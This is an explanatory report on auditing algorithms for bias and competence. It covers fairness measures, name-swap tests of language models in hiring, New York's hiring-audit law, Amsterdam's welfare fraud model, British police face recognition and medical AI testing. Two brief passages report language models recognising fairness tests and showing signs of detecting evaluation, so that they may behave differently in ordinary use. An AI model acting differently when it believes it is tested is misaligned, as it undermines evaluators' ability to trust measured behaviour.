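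Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), proved a related result for systems that give risk scores. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) explains that a system can satisfy every fairness measure at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the system perfectly separates people who will have the predicted outcome from those who won't. Neither condition is common in high-risk uses. A more accurate system reduces the conflict between measures because it makes fewer errors, but some conflict remains as long as it makes any.

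### Who bears the error that a measure ignores

Equal selection rates are the easiest measure to check because the auditor doesn't need to know who deserved selection. That is a big advantage in hiring, where an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Comparing selection rates can also reveal unfairness in the records themselves. If past managers underrated women, software that copies their ratings will look accurate against those ratings but will still select fewer women. But a tool that chose the 40 best men and 40 women at random would pass, at the expense of the most capable women.

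Missing a cancer or overlooking a good applicant means failing to select someone who should have been selected, so there is a strong case for equal true positive rates across groups in those uses. But this measure ignores false alarms. A screening tool could detect the same share of cancers in two groups of patients while leading to far more needless biopsies among the healthy members of one group.

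False positive rates matter most where a flag brings an investigation or keeps someone in prison. An innocent person can reasonably object to a higher risk of being flagged because of the group she belongs to. But in the example, equalising the rates put 90 more honest people in Group B under suspicion. The agency could instead have flagged fewer people in Group A, but it would then have missed more true cases there. Missed cases cost taxpayers money when the crime is fraud, and may do a victim much greater harm when the decision is about parole. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. It also points out that in criminal justice, base rates differ far more between men and women than between races, so the same conflict is even sharper between the sexes.

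If the same share of each group's flags is correct, a caseworker has no reason to take one group's flags more seriously than another's. This standard disadvantages innocent members of the group with the higher base rate, like the 15% in Group A.

Base rates are also open to dispute. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) cites a well-known American court dataset in which 52.3% of Black defendants and 39.1% of white defendants reoffended within two years. But such data include only the offences that came to the authorities' notice. If police watch one group more closely, the recorded gap will exceed the real one, and every error rate calculated from the data will be wrong.

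### Changing only the name

When the auditor is fairly sure that a gap is not due to chance, she has to explain it. The software may treat equally qualified applicants differently, or the applicants may differ in ways that matter for the job. A paired test distinguishes these explanations by submitting two applications that are identical except for one marker of group membership, usually a name. Economists have long tested employers this way. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) describes an American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

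Software makes such tests easy to run in large numbers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 language models act as hiring managers and decide whether to call each applicant. Each model saw 24,024 pairs of profiles, alike except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from 2023, selected only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs. Among the 13 models released later, none significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points, though two of those results were not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women. The paper describes a reversal between generations of models, but only one of the models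 tested dates from before 2024, so there is little evidence about how older models behaved.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models on job applications, loan files and emergency patients, again changing only the names. Across 40,726 requests, the models rated people, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The models rated job applicants with Black names slightly higher, by 0.047 points on a five-point scale, which is the same direction as in Gao and colleagues' study. To check that their method could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the emergency rankings. The method recovered the large ones well but could not reliably detect the smallest, so the models may still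 have small biases.

Their results also cast doubt on the usual test. When the models were given the same application under several names and then had to say what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked applications that differed only in a name or a hobby as ties every time, so a vendor that reports such ties has given very little evidence of fairness. When the authors disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality, the models volunteered that explanation only 2% of the time. In these disguised rankings, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference the authors measured.

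An audit's result also depends on which output it measures. Keita and colleagues gave five mostly older models 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions that signalled two genders and six ethnic groups. They asked for a salary estimate rather than a yes or no, and all five models gave the male versions more on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. An auditor who looked only at callbacks could therefore conclude that such models favour women, while one who looked only at pay could conclude that they favour men. But the versions also differed in their wording, with men described as a "technical lead", for example, and women as a "people manager". In a smaller test of 300 résumés, the researchers gave both sexes identical descriptions. The name, title and pronouns alone still raised the men's estimates in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior one. Where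 the researchers could detect this effect, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the different wording explained the rest.

Averages can also miss unfairness that has no consistent direction. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) studied nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. It found that changing the applicant's name hardly affected the facts in a summary but sometimes affected the sentence that judged the applicant's suitability. When another language model made hiring decisions from the summaries, some decisions changed with the name, though no group consistently lost. An impact ratio would look fine here, even if an applicant lost an interview because of her name.

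### Testing agents

Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which take actions instead of only answering questions. Morla and colleagues set out to test whether these agents discriminate, and collected 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage from four models. In the few hiring tests where names made a detectable difference, white men's names scored lowest, but the gap was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeated runs. However, each decision came from a single request to a model. In one version of the test the model could ask for more information, but it never received any and never used a tool. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent would discriminate if it searched the web for an applicant and wrote to her before deciding.

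An agent can also make assumptions about the person it works for. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 20 invented people from each of several racial, gender and political groups, and choose between two reasonable actions in everyday situations. The groups behaved differently in 506 situations. In one, only a quarter of the very conservative characters filled in the census online, while everyone in the other political groups did. They searched for such cases deliberately and rewrote scenarios that showed no difference, so the total doesn't measure how common the problem is. The results do show that a hiring audit would miss much of what an agent might assume about its user.

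### What a paired test cannot find

A name suggests not only race but also class and how familiar the person will seem, and no name-based test can fully separate these. Removing the name does not hide everything either. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that language models have made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and that applicants' identities can be inferred from the prose of their résumés even after their names are removed.

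A larger limitation of paired tests is that they change only the marker, so they cannot detect a rule that treats everyone alike but shuts out one group. Penalising career gaps, as alleged in the Workday lawsuit, could shut out disabled applicants. If an auditor changed only the name on a résumé with a two-year gap, the software might reject both versions, and the test would find no bias. Paired tests therefore work best alongside a comparison of selection rates for disabled and other applicants, which could reveal the problem if someone had recorded who was disabled.

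Barach tried to trace the gap between groups to individual decisions. His method replaces an applicant's protected characteristics, and close stand-ins for them, with those of the favoured group, then scores the applicant again. He tested it on census income data as a substitute for hiring records. Reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of the rejected people who would have been accepted after this change, compared with 6% when reviewers chose decisions by group membership alone. Even after he corrected the flagged decisions, the impact ratio stayed below 0.8. Education and working hours, which he counted as merit, were correlated with group membership. Whether to correct for those differences too depends on whether one thinks employers should be allowed to rely on them.

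### Who decides what is fair

American law is now divided on that question. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither had much to do with doing the job well. Since then, if a worker shows that a practice causes unequal results, the employer has had to prove that the practice is job-related. Even if the employer proves this, the worker can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less unequal results.

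In June 2026 the US Justice Department rejected much of this approach. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), unequal results should create liability only when they point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It argues mainly that employers who fear a bad ratio will make decisions by race to avoid one. It cites New Haven's fire department, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that it rightly tests whether any screening device measures what the job requires.

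The opinion does not change the statute, and workers can still sue over unequal results, as an employment lawyer explains in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. But according to the National Law Review, the federal agency planned to rescind, effective January 2027, its guidelines on selection procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule.

Both sides could accept the same audit figures and would still disagree about whether a gap without intent is an injustice. More calculation won't settle that question or the choice between error rates, where reducing the risk to some people increases it for others. An auditor can calculate every measure, report the uncertainty and show who would gain or lose from each choice. But she has no special authority to decide that needlessly investigating an honest claimant matters more than missing a fraud, or that 0.8 is fair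 and 0.78 is not. If a vendor pays her and lets her choose the measure, she may be tempted to pick the one on which its product does best.

Asking the public would not produce an easy answer either. Alexander and colleagues showed 500 American adults pairs of the disparities they had found and asked which one more deserved review. Different people judging the same pair agreed 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Some participants also dismissed a disparity because it matched a stereotype they believed. One thought it natural for the female characters to set off an alarm when a stranger came to the door, while another objected that the AI had made women look fearful.

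## What bias audits have found in hiring, welfare and policing

Governments use bias audits even though the public disagrees about which disparities matter. New York City makes employers publish audits of their hiring software. Amsterdam spent years testing its own model for detecting welfare fraud and then abandoned it. In Britain, a national laboratory has measured how often police face recognition picks out the wrong person. Testers found disparities in all three places, but the outcome depended mostly on who held the data and who had the power to act on the results.

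### What New York asks of employers

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers software that replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants about the tool. The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. It need not cover age or disability, which are two of the three grounds on which Derek Mobley is suing Workday.

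The law sets no pass mark for audits. If an audit found that a tool selected women at a third of the rate of men, the employer could publish that figure, keep using the tool and still comply, although applicants could sue under other discrimination laws. New York City's *2025 CEP5 Data Profile* (2025) lists this among the law's limitations. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues explain that the law relies on publicity. Job seekers are supposed to read the audits and avoid biased tools, which is meant to give employers and vendors a reason to use fairer ones.

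Employers must tell applicants how to request another selection process but do not have to provide one unless a different law requires it, for example because the applicant has a disability. Otherwise, an applicant can avoid the tool only by not applying.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two employers could use the same ranking software, and only the one that gave the ranking more weight than the interview would need an audit. Nobody outside the company can see how much weight an employer gives each.

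### Looking for the audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for bias audits, as a job seeker would, for up to half an hour each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The share with an audit was only slightly higher among the 267 employers that were then advertising jobs in New York, 14 of which had posted one.

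The study cannot show whether the roughly 95% of employers with no audit on their websites were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use automated hiring software, might have decided that its software falls outside the law, or might have posted an audit that was hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether the employer has complied. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for New York jobs.

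The students had trouble finding the audits even though they had been trained for the task. Fewer than a third of the documents they flagged as possible audits were audits. Employers put the real ones in page footers, drop-down menus and lists of frequently asked questions, often next to diversity statements and privacy notices. Job applicants without the students' training or the incentive of extra credit would probably give up sooner.

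Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these published reports fell below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

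Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad audit results. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a discrimination suit that costs the employer far more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise the company to risk the fine. If many companies do so, the published audits are a biased sample, and their average is weak evidence about hiring software in general.

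### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for over a year and collected 44 reports published up to early November 2024. Many reports covered several tools or jobs, so together they contained 116 audits. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although more than 98% of those companies reportedly use software to track applicants. Much of that software may not be covered by the law.

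In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the nine in 386 that Wright and colleagues found, because an audit that reports a dozen ratios is counted here if any one of them is low. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results that included a low ratio, a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of the rate for a white group. The rest showed no clear pattern.

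A low ratio in one of these audits may not reflect hiring at the employer that posted it, because auditors can pool data from many employers that use the same tool. Those employers may set different cut-offs and hire for different jobs. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appear to have posted results from the same underlying analyses of tools made by the vendor HireVue. An applicant to JetBlue would learn something about HireVue's software but could not tell how many of JetBlue's own applicants, if any, the figures included.

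The law also allows "test data" when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. That is reasonable if the test data resemble real applicants. But Gerchick and colleagues found one audit whose scores came from a random number generator, and another whose test data gave every group the same selection rate. Random scores favour no group, so the first audit would have looked fair however the tool treated people. Such cases were uncommon, since 75% of the reports used real records and 16% used test data (the rest did not make clear which they used). But a reader who looks only at the ratios cannot tell whether they came from real decisions or random numbers.

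An impact ratio compares each group with the group selected most often, so it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits included at least one ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had left the most selected group out of the comparison. The audits also lacked basic information: 62% omitted the job, and 86% omitted the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires that date.

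Some companies still drew confident conclusions from their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening was free of any bias, though the published version gave neither the number of applicants in each group nor the number left out. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

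### How missing data can hide a disparity

Applicants often decline to give their sex or race, and auditors exclude those applicants from the ratios. The law requires the audit to state how many applicants were excluded. In 83% of the audits Gerchick and colleagues collected, some applicants were missing data on sex, race or both, and in several audits, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

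Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. Another 60 people applied without stating their sex, and the tool selected 20 of them. The audit would report 0.90 and mention the 60 in a note. But if the 20 selected were all men and the 40 rejected were all women, the true ratio would be about 0.55.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
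|---|---|---|---|
| Known applicants only | 50 of 100 (50%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Unknowns split evenly, half of the selected from each sex | 60 of 130 (46%) | 55 of 130 (42%) | 0.92 |
| Selected unknowns all men, rejected ones all women | 70 of 120 (58%) | 45 of 140 (32%) | 0.55 |

The last row is an extreme and very unlikely case. It shows how far the true ratio could be from the published one, and collecting data on more applicants would not narrow that range if the same share kept declining to answer. The usual 95% interval would not reflect the problem either, because it accounts for chance but not for possible differences between applicants who answer and those who do not.

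Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the real audits. They assumed that all the missing applicants belonged to one group, worked out the lowest and highest selection rates that group could have had, and kept the other groups' rates as reported. On that assumption, which they accept is unrealistic, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28%, which still leaves many audits in which a passing ratio might really be a failing one.

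An auditor can learn something about the applicants with missing data without identifying their sex or race. In the example, the tool selected 33% of the applicants of unknown sex but 47.5% of the others. A gap that large suggests that the two groups differ in some way, and a careful auditor would look into why. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the selection rate for the unknown group and a range for each ratio, neither of which would require anyone to reveal their sex or race.

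### Whether anyone enforces the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In June 2025 its then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. Mayuga also said the agency had received few complaints and would continue to put education first (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

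The small number of complaints may reflect problems with the complaints system more than the quality of the software. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state's auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and that 75% of the calls never reached the right agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

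The state's auditors also rechecked 32 companies whose published audits the agency had reviewed. The agency had found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. The agency had not used its own formal procedures or consulted the city's technology office. I read these numbers as evidence of careless checking, not of how many employers break the law. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so employers that had published nothing were left out.

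The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state's auditors had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which performs bias audits and would gain business from stricter enforcement, but their account matches DLA Piper's on the main findings.

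The agency has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the approach of its new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission. The agency now has more money and staff and a data analysis division, and WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. Stronger enforcement should help with missing and defective audits. But Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so even with perfect enforcement an employer could keep a biased tool as long as it published the ratio.

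### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud detector

Dutch officials had good reason to fear a biased welfare algorithm, because one had played a leading part in a childcare benefits scandal in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal. Amsterdam still wanted software to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted it to reduce the number of investigations, raise the share that ended in rejection, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and outperform its caseworkers.

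*The Limits of Ethical AI*, a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, followed the project and found that the city had taken nearly every precaution experts recommend. The city hired consultants, sought advice from academics, tested the model extensively for bias and asked a council of welfare recipients for its opinion. The council sharply criticised the project, but the city went ahead.

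The model, called Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, including income, assets, housing and earlier benefits. It did not use sex or ethnicity, though the designers knew that other details could act as stand-ins for them. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, an enforcement officer would check each flag, a colleague would investigate if it seemed justified, and someone else would make the final decision. The city also planned to train staff not to trust the software too much.

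The training data were a weaker point because the model learned from past investigations. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect foreigners, the model could reproduce that bias. The city admitted that the label "worth investigating" was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried that label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, so the model was likely to overestimate how often caseworkers would flag someone.

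### Four measures and one correction

Amsterdam first tested its welfare fraud model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model, which depend heavily on the measure used.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
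|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the four measures. On the fourth, flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that the base rate of applicants worth investigating was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants, at least according to the labels.

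The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm, since investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and that groups should share this burden equally. This choice is defensible, but it does not give honest people in each group an equal risk of being flagged. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of each whole group, then with the base rates above, it would flag about 35% of honest non-Dutch applicants and 26% of honest Dutch applicants.

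Applicants with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely as Western applicants to be wrongly flagged. To correct this, the city reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Among applicants worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the rest. This weakened the link the model had learned between suspicion and details associated with a foreign nationality.

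On the old applications, the correction almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants, and the model now looked fairer than the caseworkers. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did an existing disadvantage for full-time parents, whom the city had not tried to help. Lighthouse Reports describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed, but this is slightly overstated because a more accurate model can reduce several gaps together.

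### The live pilot

In the summer of 2023, the model began screening every new application, and people it flagged could now face a real investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's register entry gives April to July.

The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Three months of applications is a small sample once divided into groups, so chance may explain part of the reversal. The correction may also have fitted the old applicants better than the new ones. Either way, a test on past cases had not predicted how the model would treat new applicants.

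The model also failed to achieve the city's main goal, which was to carry out fewer investigations and have a larger share of them be justified. The number of investigations rose, and those the model prompted were hardly more likely to find a problem than those caseworkers had started. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off for flagging was too low. That would have been easy to change, but there was no similarly simple way to remove the bias.

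The pilot's design made it harder than necessary to compare the model's fairness with that of caseworkers. The model did all the first screening, so the city had no caseworker decisions from the same weeks and had to rely on earlier ones. It could instead have sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers. Earlier tests had shown that the caseworkers were biased too, but differently from the model. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and people with foreign nationality somewhat less often than people with only Dutch nationality.

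In November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the pilot, and in autumn 2024, under growing political pressure, it dropped the project altogether. The work had taken about five years and cost hundreds of thousands of euros.

### Did the audit work?

Amsterdam's experience can be read as a success. The city said in advance what it wanted from the model, tested it on cases where mistakes would hurt nobody, tested it again in real use, and stopped using it when it fell short. Without these tests, Amsterdam might still be using Smart Check and believing it fair. The tests also revealed bias among the caseworkers, which few people would otherwise have measured. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency confirmed that it had never audited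 its model for bias.

Critics conclude instead that the city should never have started. The people whom the model would scrutinise had objected early on, and officials already knew that the training labels were subjective and came from past suspicion. In the critics' view, the city spent five years on the easier question of how the model's errors differed between groups. A bias audit could measure that, but it could not decide whether poor people should be scored for suspicion at all. Some critics regard such uses as incompatible with human rights however well the software performs.

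I think the evidence supports the first reading on whether the tests worked, and that the second deserves more weight than the city gave it. The final results stopped a bad system. But the problem with the labels was visible before any money was spent, and better measurement could not have removed it, because every error rate depended on a judgement about who was worth investigating. Ending the project also did not make welfare checks fair, because it returned them to caseworkers whose errors also differed between groups.

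### Face recognition and the match threshold

British police use face recognition in two main ways. With live recognition, cameras scan people in the street and software compares their faces with a watchlist of wanted people. With retrospective recognition, an officer uses a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, to search a database of custody photographs. In both cases the software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but also fewer true ones.

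The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the live facial recognition system used by London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police and published the results in 2023. At a threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of the people it should have. With a watchlist of 10,000 faces, it wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups or between men and women at that setting, but at lower thresholds the system wrongly matched Black people significantly more often.

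The police could therefore say, with some support from the NPL's results, that the system was fair at the setting they used. But an error rate of one in 6,000 leaves so few errors to compare that a real difference between groups could easily go undetected. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds.

The laboratory's tests of retrospective searches of the Police National Database, which the Home Office published in December 2025, were more conclusive. At a lower threshold setting, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people who were not in the database, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. An audit that reported only the combined figure for Black people would have hidden how much higher the rate was for Black women.

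The Home Office stressed that trained staff examine the software's matches before an officer acts on them. This review reduces the harm from false matches, but the error rates do not measure by how much. The software selects faces that resemble the suspect's, so reviewers have to reject the candidates who are easiest to mistake for the suspect.

The Guardian reported that police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the disparity but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were losing leads. The two percentages do not show how many of the lost matches were correct, so they are not enough to judge whether the leads were worth the extra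 false matches. The lower threshold helped investigators but harmed innocent people, disproportionately Black women, who did not know that anyone had made the choice.

When the results came out, the Home Office said it took them seriously and had bought a new algorithm, which independent tests had found could run without statistically significant bias. It planned to try the new algorithm in early 2026 and asked the police inspectorate to review how forces used the technology. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, was disappointed that nobody had told it about the bias earlier. The government opened a consultation on new rules for face recognition, but the findings evidently had not slowed the technology's spread. In January 2026 the government announced 40 more vans for live recognition, though these do not search the national database, so that database's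 error rates do not apply to them directly.

### Who could see the results, and who could act on them

| | Who held the data | Could the results stop the system? | What could the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring in New York | Employers and vendors, who supplied it to auditors | Not under Local Law 144 | Summaries on employers' websites, if the employer posted one |
| Welfare in Amsterdam | The city | Yes, and the city stopped it | Code, documents and group totals, after a records request |
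| Police searches in Britain | The police and the Home Office | They led to a higher threshold, which police chiefs then reversed | The database results, more than a year after police chiefs learned of the bias |

In all three cases the organisation that used the system controlled the evidence about it. Even the journalists in Amsterdam never saw individual records, because European privacy law prevented the city from sharing them. The journalists wrote tests for the city to run and had to trust that the totals it returned were genuine. They saw no sign of tampering, though the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Other public bodies could copy this arrangement, preferably with someone independent running the tests.

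The main difference between Amsterdam and the other two cases is that Amsterdam said beforehand what its system had to achieve. When investigations went up instead of down, officials could not easily call the pilot a success. New York's employers have no such standard, and British police chiefs weighed bias against lost leads only after they knew what they would lose by using the fairer setting. Political pressure also helped to end Smart Check, so a target set in advance may not be enough unless people insist on it.

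Published results are also less useful if nobody keeps them up to date. Amsterdam's public register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do. The pilot had contradicted both claims two years earlier. The entry lists careful safeguards but does not mention that the model had failed.

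## Testing competence before use: the case of medicine

Amsterdam had to run its fraud model on real applicants to learn that it failed on competence as well as fairness. Medical researchers have more practice at finding such failures before a system is put into use. They have tested AI with exam questions, on old records, alongside doctors who weren't shown its output, and in a trial with more than 100,000 women. A system that does well in the easier tests often does worse in the harder ones.

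### A ladder of evidence

The main kinds of evidence fall into a rough order, each usually closer to real care than the one before, and slower or more expensive to get.

| Evidence | What the testers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Ask exam-style questions with known answers | How the system copes with missing information and real users |
| Test on past records | Run it on old cases whose outcome is known | Failures in other hospitals, or with live data that arrive late |
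| External validation | Run it on people and places that played no part in building it | Whether staff would act on the output, and whether that would help |
| Silent running | Score current patients but hide the scores from staff | How the output changes care |
| Randomised trial | Assign patients by chance to care with or without the system | Rare harms, and results in other settings |
| Supervised use | Let it act on real patients while clinicians check it | What would have happened without it, and mistakes the clinicians share |

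At every level of testing, the testers have to choose the exact task, what counts as the correct answer, which errors matter most, and what to compare the system against. This comparator is usually the people or process the system would replace or assist.

A good test result can be nearly irrelevant, depending on which task was tested and what counted as a correct answer. Doctronic, a company whose software renews prescriptions in Utah, supported its application to the state with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, whose authors included the company's two founders. The software's treatment plan agreed with the doctor's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. But diagnosing a new patient is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become dangerous. The study also mostly treated the doctor's decision as correct, so the software got credit for any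 mistake it shared with the doctor. Experts reviewed the cases in which the diagnoses differed and judged the software's performance superior in 36.1% of them.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a system gets right. It combines two abilities that doctors measure separately:

- sensitivity: of the people who have the condition, the share whom the system flags (the true positive rate under its medical name)
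- specificity: of the people who do not have it, the share whom the system leaves alone (100% minus the false positive rate)

Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1% of people have the disease. Among 10,000 people, 100 are ill, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy people. Only 90 of its 1,080 flags are correct, or about 8%. In symbols, with b for the base rate,

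share of correct flags = (sensitivity × b) ÷ [sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)]

The test is 90% accurate, but a program that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate, because only 1% of the people tested have the disease, and it would miss every case. Most of the test's errors are false alarms among the large healthy group, so if specificity rose to 99%, nearly half the flags would be correct.

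As with face recognition, lowering the threshold for a flag raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. Where to set it depends on the harm each error does. A missed cancer can kill someone, while a false alarm in screening usually means more tests and some frightening weeks. For a prescription renewal, approving a drug that has become unsafe is generally worse than referring the patient to a doctor unnecessarily, though a long wait for the doctor can also do harm.

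### Passing the exam

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. It is cheap, and anyone can use it to compare two models. But its questions tend to end up on the internet, where developers collect training text, and a model trained on a question can answer it from memory. Suppose a model can work out 70% of a benchmark's questions, but 30% of the benchmark was in its training data. If it gets all of the leaked questions right and 70% of the rest, it will score 79%, ahead of a rival that can work out 75% and was trained on none of them. Test-makers can keep their questions secret, but then outsiders cannot check their quality. Some models also show signs of detecting when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

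Even a benchmark with no leaks differs from a consultation, because an exam question normally supplies the facts needed to answer it, while a person with a headache may not know which facts matter. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes a randomised study of this problem, published in Nature Medicine in 2026. Doctors wrote medical scenarios, such as a young man developing a severe headache after a night out. Nearly 1,300 online participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as see a GP or go to hospital. Some used a language model, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a web search.

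When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, again no better than the control group. In 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes misled them, according to Nature Asia (2026). Simulated conversations did not predict these problems either.

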